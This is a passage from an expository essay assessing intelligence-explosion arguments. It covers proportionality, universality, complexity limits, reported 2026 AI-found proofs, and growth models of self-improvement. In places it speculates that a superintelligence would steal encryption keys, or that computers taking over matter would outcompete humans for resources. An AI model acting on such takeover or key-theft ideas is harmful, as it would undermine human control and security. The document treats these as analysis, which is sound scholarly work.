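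This evidence depends partly on the choice of scale. In chess ratings, every extra 400 points multiplies the stronger player's expected odds by ten, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in odds. Chalmers and Walsh both acknowledge that growth can be exponential on one scale and linear on another. Nobody has identified the scale on which a gain in intelligence should bring an equal percentage gain in design ability. Thorstad's evidence therefore falls short of a refutation, but the lack of such a scale is a worse problem for Chalmers, whose argument needs one.

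Thorstad thinks claims this extraordinary need extraordinary evidence, so the burden of proof lies with those who expect an explosion. He called their growth assumptions "implausible" in a 2022 working paper and "undersupported" in the later version, and the milder word fits his arguments better.

### Whether a capable machine can improve itself

Yampolskiy thought Walsh's strongest objection was probably the one about "meta-intelligence", which distinguishes the ability to do a task from the ability to get better at it. A network does not improve deep learning by learning to recognise speech. Walsh pointed out that, as of 2016, people had made all the improvements to deep learning algorithms. People also find it much easier to learn a new skill than to get better at learning in general.

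Yampolskiy replied that a superintelligence would by definition outperform people at everything, including AI research. That is true, but the argument is meant to explain how a superintelligence arises, so it cannot assume one. A better reply draws on the general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026. Improving an AI system consists largely of writing programs and running experiments, and these models can do a good deal of both, whereas a speech recogniser could do neither. Walsh's distinction is still sound, but it no longer separates what AI can do from what AI research requires as sharply as it did.

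Earlier attempts at self-improving programs had all stalled. In *Self-improving AI*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007) describes AM and Eurisko, two programs by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that seemed to learn well for a time and then stopped making progress. Many researchers came to regard the idea of unlimited self-improvement as the "bootstrap fallacy".

Hall disagreed with them, citing mainly the example of the scientific community. Any one scientist has a limited memory and eventually dies, but science as a whole has no obvious ceiling and has repeatedly replaced its own basic concepts. He argued that if people can build a machine that matches a human, they can build one that works like the whole community. This is a good reason to think self-improvement need not stop at a fixed level, but it isn't evidence for the proportionality thesis, because science has kept advancing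 partly by employing more and more scientists.

Walsh also asked why human intelligence should be the tipping point, since it is only one level on a spectrum that runs from cockroaches upwards, and people may not be clever enough to start a runaway at all. Yampolskiy's answer relies on the Church–Turing thesis. A simpler answer is that human level matters because people currently design AI, so a machine that matches them at this job can join or replace them. A machine could begin to help well before it equals people at everything else, but Walsh is right that this help does not guarantee a runaway.

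Walsh's "fast thinking dog" objection, adapted from Vinge, is that speed alone does not make a mind more intelligent, because a faster dog still can't play chess. Yampolskiy replied that nobody has run the experiment, and that an old Intel 286 processor is too slow to recognise live speech but could do it if it were faster. The examples differ because the processor can already run the right program, while the dog may have nothing like it. Recent models give better answers to hard problems when they have longer to work on them, so speed matters more than Walsh allowed once a machine has the basic ability.

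### Limits to intelligence

Physical laws limit any machine, and Walsh saw no reason to assume that these limits lie far above human intelligence. Kelly asked why people could not already be at the maximum. Chalmers had already argued that it would be surprising if evolution happened to have just reached the upper bound. Machines now play chess and Go far better than any person, so people were nowhere near the limit in at least those two games. Intelligence probably has a limit, but it would prevent superintelligence only if it were close to the human level.

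Walsh's last objection is that some problems are beyond any computer, however much it improves. Yampolskiy replied that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve them. This seems correct, because people can't solve undecidable problems either, and a machine could be far better than people at engineering or medicine without being able to solve them.

### One intelligence or many

All of this assumes that "more intelligent" has a clear meaning, which Kelly denies. Squirrels remember the locations of thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. He thinks of minds as mixtures of many abilities and expects AI to produce many new mixtures, some better than people in particular ways. He also thinks that engineering involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything won't do anything especially well.

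Chalmers had anticipated the first part of this objection. He restated his argument without the concept of intelligence, using two abilities, G and H. G, which might be programming ability, is self-amplifying, meaning that people can create machines with more G than they have, and that any increase in a system's G brings at least a proportionate increase in the G of the machines it can create. H is an ability people care about, such as scientific reasoning, that reaches any given level if G rises far enough. Unless there are defeaters, both G and H then explode.

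Kelly's acorn example is not an objection to this version, since a machine could be bad at finding acorns and still have a G that grows explosively. But this version still depends on the proportionality thesis, now applied to G, and it raises a new question about how closely the abilities are linked. Better programming might bring better science without bringing wisdom or happiness. An explosion could therefore be narrower than most advocates expect.

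In 2011, the computer scientist Nick Szabo argued on economic grounds that specialised machines would easily outcompete a general intelligence, even if someone managed to build one. Modern economies depend on extreme specialisation, and computers had taken over human work one task at a time, beginning with arithmetic. He expected this to continue.

Later developments have weakened this objection more than the others. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with two systems built for mathematics. A year later it reached the gold-medal standard with a version of Gemini, its general-purpose model. Businesses now use the same few models for programming, translation and legal drafting. Specialised programs still outperform general models in some narrow fields, including chess, but a general model can use them as tools. The trade-off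 that Kelly and Szabo relied on exists, but it seems to be much smaller than they expected for models that learn many subjects together.

Szabo was more successful in predicting that machine learning would improve much faster in areas that a computer can simulate accurately than in the rest of life. Progress has been especially fast in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether an answer works. This counts against the expectation that an explosion in programming ability would bring similar gains in every other ability.

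He also thought an unpredictable future was nothing new, because stock markets and the weather are already unpredictable. Few people in the early 1950s foresaw the sexual revolution, yet it isn't called a singularity. But the general pattern of the weather can be predicted, whereas Vinge expected present models to fail much more broadly. The objection applies to Vinge's limit of prediction but not to Chalmers's argument, because an intelligence explosion could be perfectly predictable.

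### Circular scenarios and the example of Intel

Hall accepted that self-improvement could be unlimited, but he was much more skeptical of stories in which a single AI takes off overnight. In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009), he called many of them circular because they seem to assume from the start the superhuman abilities that self-improvement is supposed to produce. He estimated that 30,000 people were working to improve AI, and argued that one human-level machine would add only one more worker, too few to make a noticeable difference. He thought the machine would do better to earn money as an accountant and buy its upgrades from others.

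Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel reply, in IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, that the process needs less at the start than Hall thought. The only prerequisite, they argue, is an AI that can understand its own design. Some people would already understand that design, so the AI needs only human-level ability, and the scenario is not circular. One such AI would add only one worker, however, unless someone copied it.

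Hall also considered copies, imagining that all 30,000 researchers resigned and spent their salaries on running 30,000 AIs in their place. If hardware and software kept improving at their usual rates, the AIs would be doing the work of about 5 billion people ten years later. Hall presented this as an upper limit that nobody was likely to reach. Even so, the research workforce in his scenario more than triples every year, which many people would call an explosion. His objection works against the lone machine in a basement but not against an industry that replaces its staff with AI.

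Part of Hall's case is also out of date. He argued that if programming were easy to automate, programmers would already have tools that made them drastically more productive. They didn't have such tools in 2009, but they do now. But Hall also expected that any such advance would quickly reach human programmers as a tool, so that no single AI could have exclusive use of it, and that is roughly what happened.

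The technologist Ramez Naam offered Intel as a counterexample in 2014. Intel employs tens of thousands of people and uses a vast number of computers to design better chips, which then go into the computers that help design the next generation. This feedback loop has existed for decades. It helped keep chips improving at a steady exponential rate, but the doublings did not speed up. The economist Robin Hanson had raised the related case of companies whose tools improve one another in the 2008 debate collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky.

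The best reply is that Intel's chips did not improve Intel's engineers. Faster computers sped up simulations and layout, but people still did the rest, so human work was the bottleneck. Salamon (2011) had already described the difference: an AI that improves itself "improves the thing that does the improving". Hertling, replying to Naam, added that software can spread in a way that experts cannot. If computing costs keep falling, an AI that at first needs 10,000 computers will need only one twenty years later, and there can then be many of them.

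Naam's example still supports the weaker claim that a feedback loop can run for decades without running away, so the existence of a loop is not by itself evidence of an explosion. AI companies in 2026 have automated much more of the loop than Intel ever did, but people still do part of the work. Nobody has yet observed the case Chalmers describes, in which AI systems themselves design their successors.

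### What the argument leaves open

Even if every objection fails and the proportionality thesis is true, Chalmers's argument doesn't establish how quickly an intelligence explosion would happen. In the example with gains of 10 percent, the same reasoning applies whether the 49 generations come one a week and take less than a year, or come one a decade and take 490 years.

Chalmers gets "soon after" by separately assuming that AI+ will run on much faster hardware than the brain. He also describes a "speed explosion", which Yudkowsky put in its simplest form in 1996. If computing speed doubles after every two subjective years of the designers' work, and the designers are themselves computers, the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on. Speed becomes infinite after four years, a finite-time blow-up, but this result comes entirely from the assumption that each doubling needs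 the same amount of thinking and nothing else, such as factories or experiments, which do not speed up just because the designers do.

The starting date is no better supported. Chalmers chose "within centuries" out of caution rather than deriving it, and nothing in the premises favours 2030 over 2130. Argument alone can show that an intelligence explosion is possible if the premises hold, and that the proportionality thesis is the premise most in need of evidence, but not how fast the explosion would be or when it would begin.

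## What universal computation implies about minds beyond ours

Chalmers could assume that the brain is a machine without saying what kind. If the brain's work is computation, the theory of computation implies that a universal computer with the right program can do the same work. Engineers can build such a computer from parts far faster than neurons.

That "if" goes beyond the Church–Turing thesis, which covers only what a person could calculate by following fixed rules. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Hutter (2012) assumes a stronger, physical version, in which a Turing machine can calculate everything in nature, including human minds and bodies. This version is a claim about physics and could turn out to be false. Nobody has yet found a physical process that a computer could not simulate in principle, although simulating some, such as large quantum systems, would take ordinary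 computers impossibly long.

Hutter puts the brain's capacity at 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. Researchers get similar figures by counting neurons and synapses, by scaling up simulations of tiny pieces of brain, and by comparing speech-recognition programs with the part of the brain that handles sound. The fastest supercomputers passed 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second in 2022, so if these estimates are right, these machines are already at least a hundred times faster than a brain. To think like a person, they would also need a suitable program. Universality guarantees that one exists, but someone still has to find it.

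### Whether universality makes the human level special

Walsh asked why human intelligence should be a tipping point. Yampolskiy answers that, under the Church–Turing thesis, a person with unlimited paper and a universal Turing machine can compute exactly the same things. He adds that some experts, including Bostrom and Kurzweil, consider the human level special for this reason and not out of vanity.

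Universality does seem to separate people from other animals. A person can follow any list of written rules, and as far as anyone knows, no dog or chimpanzee can. Among machines, though, universality is very easy to achieve. A home computer from 1982 is universal if we ignore its limited memory, and nobody thinks it could have started an intelligence explosion. If universality were enough to start one, it would have happened in the 1940s. It didn't because a universal machine still needs good programs, and those early machines lacked them.

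In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil responds to what he calls the "criticism from the Church–Turing thesis". According to this criticism, no computer will ever match a person because people can solve problems that no Turing machine can, such as predicting for every possible program whether it will ever stop. He argues that people can't solve these problems in general either. They make educated guesses that work in some cases, and machines can do the same, often faster.

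The history of mathematics supports him. A short program can search for whole numbers that violate Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if it finds any. A general method for deciding whether programs stop would have settled the theorem. Instead, mathematicians needed about 350 years to prove that this program never stops, and their proof doesn't help with most other programs.

### The ceiling on computing power

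In *The Singularity Is Far*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2008) used universality to argue against the notion that superintelligent machines would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. This was the only part of the singularity idea he had "real trouble" with, and he accepted that such machines were possible. He then thought human-level AI was probably centuries or millennia away, but he later gave up that view.

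His reason comes from comparing types of machine. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and no tape to write on. Suppose one with 1,000 states has to check whether a row of 0s is followed by equally many 1s. There are 1,001 possible counts of 0s from 0 to 1,000, so at least two of them leave the machine in the same state. If the same number of 1s then follows, it gives the same answer for both counts, even when only one of them matches. Extra time does not help. A Turing machine does the job easily by crossing off one 0 and one 1 at a time.

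Turing machines provably differ in kind from finite automata. Aaronson argues that no machines are as far above Turing machines as Turing machines are above finite automata. Past a certain threshold, every machine can simulate every other, though at different speeds. A person who thought ten thousand times faster would be impressive, but the rest of us could still understand history by playing it in "extreme slow motion".

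The limit on what machines can compute depends on physics as well as mathematics. Mathematicians can define machines that exceed it, such as the Zeno machine. This machine takes half a second for its first step, a quarter of a second for its second and so on, so it completes infinitely many steps within a second. It could determine whether any given program ever stops by running it for infinitely many steps, while Turing proved that no ordinary machine can determine this for every program. Hutter notes that modern physics raises severe barriers to such infinite computation.

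Taken literally, Yudkowsky's speed explosion would produce a Zeno machine. Each doubling would take half as long as the last, so the computer would complete infinitely many steps within four years. With enough memory, it could then answer questions that no ordinary computer can, and would therefore differ from ordinary computers in kind. If the doublings stopped before then, the result would be a very fast ordinary computer, and Aaronson's ceiling would still hold.

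### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, makes the bolder claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that creating explanations, like computing, has a threshold of universality, and that people have already crossed it. On his view, one universal explainer can in principle explain whatever another can. People are slow and forgetful, but computers and other tools can make up for that. He concludes that a mind could surpass ours only in speed and memory. He also argues that claiming some things will always be beyond our understanding amounts to an appeal to the supernatural.

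The parallel with computing is incomplete. Turing defined his machines exactly and then described one that could imitate all the others. Nobody has defined explanation precisely enough to do the same for minds, so Deutsch's universality is a conjecture. People have come to understand atoms and galaxies, though their ancestors didn't need to understand either to survive. This supports the conjecture by showing that human understanding reaches far, but it doesn't prove it, because people would not notice ideas they were unable to have. Deutsch's opponents have a similar difficulty, since they can't give an example of a thought that nobody can think.

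### Imitating one second of a fast machine

Both arguments rely on people catching up with a faster mind if they have enough time. If a machine performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a person with pencil and paper imitates it at one operation a second without sleeping, one second of the machine's work takes the person 10<sup>15</sup> seconds, or about 32 million years. The table includes two smaller differences in speed.

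| How many times faster the machine is | Time to follow one second | Time to follow one day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (Aaronson's example) | 2.8 hours | 27 years |
| 1 million | 12 days | 2,700 years |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 32 million years | 2.7 trillion years |

In Aaronson's example, slow motion is practical for short stretches, since a scholar could spend a career on one important day. It is hopeless in the last row, because 2.7 trillion years is about 200 times the age of the universe.

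Yet 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second is the low estimate for a human brain. At one operation a second, a person would need 32 million years to follow a single second of their own brain's work, but people still understand themselves and each other fairly well. Imitating a mind operation by operation is therefore a hopeless way to understand it, and the 32 million years don't prove that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible.

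Memory is just as much of a problem. If the machine has 10<sup>15</sup> characters of memory and a page holds 3,000, the person needs more than 300 billion pages, a stack over twice as high as the Earth is wide. Without the paper, a person is strictly speaking a finite automaton, and so is every real computer. A machine with more memory can therefore do things that a smaller one never could, even with unlimited time. In practice, this would matter as much as a difference in kind, though it doesn't count as one here because the definition gives the older system unlimited memory too.

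### Whether following the steps is understanding

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern imagines an ant with billions of years and whole galaxies of notebooks. Gwern grants that the ant could perhaps work through everything that happens in human civilization, but says the understanding would be in the notebooks, not the ant. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with the example of a man who follows a rulebook to answer questions in Chinese without understanding them.

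If the world's eight billion people divided the 10<sup>15</sup> operations perfectly among themselves, they could imitate one second of the machine's computation in about a day and a half. Each person would do about 125,000 trivial steps, and none of them would know afterwards what the machine had been thinking about.

Deutsch would presumably answer that understanding comes from explanations, which leave out nearly all the steps. That is how people understand a chess program or a large company. But it works only where a short explanation exists. In 2007 a team of programmers showed by computation that perfect play by both sides in draughts (checkers) ends in a draw. A person can check any one line of play but can't take in all of them, and there may be no short explanation for the draw.

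Some information has no shorter description, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings of 0s and 1s. Fewer than one in a thousand long strings can come from a program more than ten digits shorter than the string itself. A superintelligence's ideas would not be random strings, so many of them might have good summaries, but nobody knows how many.

The slow-motion argument also applies only after the fact. Replaying a fast mind's decisions helps a historian, but someone who wants to predict them has to work them out before the machine does. Aaronson's ceiling therefore leaves Vinge's limit on prediction in place. It counts against Vinge's "strongly" superhuman mind, if that means one that differs in kind from ours, but it allows the "weakly" superhuman mind, which is merely faster. A mind ten thousand times faster than its human rivals would have the equivalent of 27 years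 to think for each of their days.

### Speed explosions and intelligence explosions

Hutter asks what people would observe if computing power exploded. He distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computing resources grow rapidly, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises far beyond the human level. To separate the two, he imagines a society of software minds in a simulated world.

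If engineers speed up the minds and their simulated surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice no change, except that the outside world, if they can see it, appears to slow down. If the speed reached infinity at a definite date, the inhabitants would experience an endless future before that date, and the outside world would appear to slow to a stop.

People outside would see the reverse. For a while they could record events and study them in slow motion, falling further behind, but eventually their recording equipment would fail to keep up. Efficient minds would also compress their messages, and perfectly compressed data look like random noise to anyone else. Because the insiders would feel no explosion and the outsiders would see only noise, Hutter wonders whether an intelligence explosion would have happened at all.

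Hutter's puzzle depends on the software world being isolated from ours. If its inhabitants designed medicines or published proofs, people could judge the results without following the thoughts behind them, and that is much closer to how AI is developing. He also considers an outward explosion, in which computers take over more and more matter. People outside would soon be competing with the computers for resources and losing, so they would notice the explosion without an intelligence test.

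If a mind speeds up but its surroundings don't, it can think longer about each observation, which should improve its decisions. But it also gets fewer observations for each hour of its own thinking, and Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with little information. Kelly's biologist has the same problem while waiting for cells to grow.

Intelligence may also have a maximum. Noughts and crosses, for example, has a perfect strategy that no amount of speed can improve. Hutter and the AI researcher Shane Legg defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, has the highest score, but no computer can run it because its decisions are not computable. Real machines could get ever closer to AIXI without reaching it.

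Hutter shows that even if intelligence has a maximum, whether it appears to explode can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a chess program's intelligence rises steadily from 0 to a maximum of 1 over a year. If we instead score the same program as one divided by its distance from the maximum, its score is 10 after nine-tenths of the year, 1,000 after 99.9 percent, and infinite at the end. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, though he adds that a tiny advantage can decide who wins, as it does in a sprint. He doubts that people are already near the top of his scale but says he can't rule it out.

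### Bringsjord's argument from classes of machine

In *Belief in the Singularity Is Logically Brittle*, a 2012 reply to Chalmers, the logician and AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord argued that the theory of computation could refute Chalmers outright. Computer science ranks machines in classes, with finite automata below Turing machines and hypothetical devices such as the Zeno machine above them. An ordinary computer is in the class of Turing machines, and no amount of computing will lift it or its successors into a higher class. If superintelligence requires a higher class, he reasoned, ordinary AI can never lead to it. Bringsjord had also argued in earlier work that human minds are above Turing machines, in which case computers could not fully match even people.

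The argument fails unless superintelligence requires a higher class, and there is little reason to think it does. The best and worst chess programs are both in the class of Turing machines, yet the best always beats the worst. Chalmers defines intelligence by behaviour, so his whole sequence from AI to superintelligence could take place within a single class.

Bringsjord's argument also confuses computing with building. A machine hardly more complicated than the one that prints 0 1 0 1 is much too simple to be universal, but it could print the complete rules of a universal computer and stop. An ordinary computer could not simulate a Zeno machine, but if physics allowed such a device, a robot controlled by an ordinary computer might be able to build one. Bringsjord's premises do imply that computers can't reach a higher class by computation alone, and Aaronson would agree.

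### Whether computational cost would stop an explosion

The discussion so far has ignored limits on time and memory. Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that the resources a computation needs matter to philosophy as well as to engineering. A machine could carry on a conversation by looking up its replies in a table that lists a sensible reply to every possible conversation of 1,000 characters. With 30 characters to choose from, the table would need about 10<sup>1477</sup> entries, but the observable universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms.

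Some critics think computing demands of this kind will stop machines from improving themselves. In 3-SAT, a standard example of a hard problem, the task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition offers up to three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or D is true". With 50 variables there are about 10<sup>15</sup> combinations, so a machine that tests 10<sup>15</sup> a second could try them all in about a second. With 100 variables it would need 40 million years. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only ten more variables in the same time.

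Naam, who used Intel as a counterexample to the intelligence explosion, applied this reasoning to AI design. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its human makers could design a mind only 1.4 times as intelligent as those humans, or about 70 percent as intelligent as itself. Naam concluded that an intelligence explosion would not follow.

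Gwern finds this senseless as it stands, because the AI could copy itself and get a successor 100 percent as intelligent. Naam's second version assumes a fixed amount of computing, so that each further gain is smaller. Gwern replies that an AI could obtain more computers. He also points out that Good's and Vinge's arguments don't require intelligence to grow forever, and would still work if growth stopped somewhere well above the human level.

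Gwern objects more broadly that complexity theory mostly describes exact solutions to the worst cases of a problem as it grows towards infinity, which people rarely need. The travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is known to be hard, yet programmers have found the best route through 85,900 cities. By 2007 they also had a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05 percent of the best possible. One planning program solved a logic problem with nearly 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds, although trying every combination would be infeasible. Practical problems usually have a structure that a good program can exploit.

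He also doubts that a small advantage has small effects. In 2016 the chess program Komodo's rating implied a score of about 94 percent against the world champion Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match about 99.8 percent of the time. Chess is a hard problem in the theorists' sense, but that did not prevent programs from surpassing human players.

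These examples refute the claim that hard problems must keep AI close to the human level. They don't show that improvement will be fast, and complexity is still a reasonable first guess at difficulty. Complexity matters most when someone has chosen a problem because it is hard, as in encryption. Trying every 128-bit key at 10<sup>15</sup> a second would take about 10<sup>16</sup> years, so a superintelligence would gain almost nothing by searching that way. It would look for a weakness in the code or steal the key instead. Gwern notes that, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the US National Security Agency relies heavily on such methods, including tapping cables and intercepting computers in the post.

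Yampolskiy once argued that if some problems are inherently hard, better solutions would have to come from more hardware, not higher intelligence. The logic solvers are evidence against this. Programmers made them far better by finding cleverer methods, and an intelligent machine would be expected to find such methods too.

### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, critics could add that the difficulty of 3-SAT was close to a law of nature. Even with the best algorithms, each extra variable multiplied the work by about 1.3. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, no algorithm could bring that factor arbitrarily close to 1. Hundreds of results about the difficulty of other problems depended on this hypothesis.

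OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the hypothesis on 26 October, using different algorithms and computer-checked proofs. An internal Claude model had found the core of Anthropic's algorithm ten days earlier without human input, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026). A simpler refutation followed within a month, according to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

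The improvement is real but grows extremely slowly with the number of variables, *n*. The old exponent was *n* times a constant. The new one replaces that constant with a factor proportional to log log *n* / √log *n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. With base-2 logarithms, this expression equals 1 at 65,536 variables and falls to a half only at 2<sup>256</sup>, or about 10<sup>77</sup>, which is not far short of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

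Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated the problem size at which the algorithm's proven running time starts to beat the best older methods. In the most favourable case he studied, which already includes his own improvements, that size is about 2<sup>420</sup>, or 10<sup>126</sup>, conditions. No practical problem will ever be that large. He also proved that, by his way of estimating the computation required, no algorithm built on the same grid pattern can gain anything on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2<sup>6000</sup> variables. A usable version would therefore need a new idea, not just better engineering.

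The theory of hard problems needs little change. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to a weaker assumption from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. It allows the exponent in the running time to fall below *n*, but not to *n*<sup>0.99</sup> or *n* raised to any other fixed power below 1. The new algorithms are consistent with this assumption, and most of the old hardness results still hold with a slightly smaller exponent.

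The gains extend beyond 3-SAT. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, showed that an ordinary machine can imitate an imaginary one that follows every branch of a search at once, with a similar speedup over the obvious method. But problems whose solution must form a single connected network don't obviously benefit, according to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), because the natural way of translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

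The refutation weakens the complexity argument against a singularity mainly by example. Gwern had warned that such arguments may rely on conjectures that experts widely believe but that could turn out to be false, as this hypothesis did. Machines found the flaw, which people had missed for 27 years. But Ryan Williams, a leading researcher in the field, had long doubted the hypothesis in public, and he told AFP that he felt vindicated, in an interview published by The Standard as *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Impagliazzo expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside his field.

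The larger question of whether P equals NP remains open. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of their size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check that quickly. The new algorithms are still far too slow to put 3-SAT in P. If P did equal NP and the algorithm were practical, finding a proof would be about as easy as checking one, and AI research would probably speed up enormously. If the classes differ, the limit applies to human brains as much as to computers. Aaronson points out, in a passage that Gwern quotes, that robots could still take over, since they would only need better rules of thumb than ours.

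### A proven limit on matrix multiplication

The other big result of the autumn was a limit that no intelligence can get around. Most of a neural network's running time goes to multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The schoolbook method for two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> multiplications, and by 2024 theorists had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many expected it to fall to 2, which is the lowest conceivable value because the answer alone contains *n*<sup>2</sup> numbers.

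OpenAI's AI has now proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes the two halves of the result. In October OpenAI showed that algorithms can get arbitrarily close to 9/4, and human researchers soon proved this in other ways. In November it showed that no algorithm can do better. This second proof assumes a better algorithm and uses it to compress a certain kind of network repeatedly, until the network uses fewer resources than another theorem allows.

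Theorists find it much harder to prove limits like this than to find faster algorithms. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that Aaronson was less surprised by the value 9/4 than by the prospect of proving any exponent above 2.

The theorem also sets a minimum of *n*<sup>9/4</sup>/2 multiplications or divisions for *n* × *n* matrices. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method needs 10<sup>12</sup> multiplications and the minimum is 5 × 10<sup>8</sup>. A self-improving AI could therefore never reduce the schoolbook number by more than a factor of 2,000, however intelligent it became. The real saving would probably be much smaller, because methods with low exponents tend to have large overheads. Maier expects no change to practical computing.

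A factor of 2,000 would still be an enormous improvement, and the theorem limits only exact multiplication of arbitrary matrices. An AI could gain further efficiency by accepting approximate answers, skipping entries that are zero, or designing a network that needs fewer multiplications.

### What theory leaves to measurement

Theory settles one of the four senses of discontinuity. If brains and machines both do ordinary computation, no machine can differ in kind from a person with unlimited time and paper. The exception would be a machine that completed infinitely many steps in a finite time, which physics probably forbids. Differences of degree could still be so large that a person would need 32 million years to do what a machine does in one second.

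Complexity theory cannot predict how quickly machines would open up such a gap. To give a problem a complexity class, someone has to state it exactly and define its size. Nobody has done this for the problem of designing a better AI, so Naam's square law and Chalmers's proportionality thesis were only assumptions. The speed depends on how much extra research each further improvement takes, and that figure has to come from records of actual research.

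## Mathematical models of self-improvement

The speed of an intelligence explosion depends on how much each improvement shortens the wait for the next. In the simplest model, Yudkowsky's 1996 speed explosion, machines keep doubling their own speed, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the total time is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years. Hutter observes that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, would then imply its own breakdown, through runaway acceleration rather than the slowdown most people expect.

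Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, had published essentially the same model in 1985, as the philosopher Toby Ord recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that a singularity doesn't require regular doublings. Suppose the second generation of machines is four times as fast as the first, the third nine times, and so on through the squares. If the first generation takes two years to design its successor, the infinite series takes about 3.3 years. If later generations are only two, three and four times as fast as the first, and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity.

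### The growth equation

Most later models replace these separate steps with smooth growth. In the form Ord takes as standard, the rate of improvement depends on the level already reached:

d*I*/d*t* = *cI*<sup>*k*</sup>

Here *I* is the machines' intelligence, *c* sets the starting pace, and *k* measures how strongly intelligence feeds back into its own growth. Growth is exponential when *k* is 1, slower than exponential when *k* is below 1, and hyperbolic when *k* is above 1. In the table, *I* starts at 1 and *c* is 0.5 a year.

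| Year | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

Yudkowsky's series corresponds to *k* = 2, because doubling the designers' speed doubles the percentage growth rate. Chalmers's proportionality thesis corresponds to *k* = 1 if every generation of machines takes the same time to build the next.

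Small changes in *k* matter so much because they compound. Each doubling takes 2<sup>1−*k*</sup> times as long as the one before. When *k* is 1.1, each doubling is about 7 percent shorter than the last, and the total time for infinitely many doublings is finite, whereas when *k* is 0.9, each doubling is about 7 percent longer. After four years the faster curve has reached 9.3, the exponential 7.4, and the slower curve 6.2. Telling them apart at that point would require a far better measure of intelligence than any that exists. After twenty years the faster curve has reached infinity, while the exponential is at about 22,000 and the slower curve is at 1,024.

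The choice of measure also changes *k*. If intelligence grows exponentially on one scale, its logarithm grows linearly, so *k* is 1 on the first scale and 0 on the second. Ord shows that taking the logarithm doesn't remove a blow-up, because the logarithm of a quantity that reaches infinity also reaches infinity. Switching to a scale with a maximum does remove it, as in Hutter's chess example. A machine that stopped making mistakes on a narrow set of tasks would have an infinite average time between mistakes on those tasks, but could still be worse than people at others.

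### Ceilings and minimum times

No physical machine can become infinitely intelligent on a measure that requires infinite speed or memory, so a realistic version of the equation needs a ceiling. Suppose *k* is 1.5, as in the last column of the table, but growth tapers off as *I* approaches 1,000. Intelligence then passes 10 after 2.7 years, 100 after 3.6, 500 after 3.9 and 900 after 4.1, and then levels off. This steep S-curve is hard to distinguish from a true blow-up for more than three and a half years, and the difference might not matter much to people living through it.

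The height of the ceiling matters. Ord points out that an explosion might stop well below the limits of physics because silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data had reached their own limits. A ceiling of 3 would leave little room for an explosion, even with the same *k*.

Ord's main contribution concerns a different limit, which he calls the generation time: the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes. In a smooth equation, every tiny improvement starts helping immediately, but an AI company has to design, train and test a model before the model can help with its successor. Ord proves that growth in such steps can reach infinity at a definite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Even enormous improvements per generation cannot make up for a fixed generation time, because only finitely many generations fit into any finite period.

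Suppose no doubling in Yudkowsky's series can take less than a month. The first five doublings still take just under four years, but after that computer speed doubles once a month and remains finite. By the end of the fifth year the computers are about 260,000 times as fast as at the start. Ord therefore expects an explosion, if there is one, to pass through a period of rising growth rates, then very fast but steady exponential growth, and finally a plateau. Rising growth rates alone do not imply that growth will reach infinity in finite time. If a measure of intelligence grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, and the pattern continued, it would eventually outgrow every exponential but still be finite at every point in time.

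### From intelligence to returns to research

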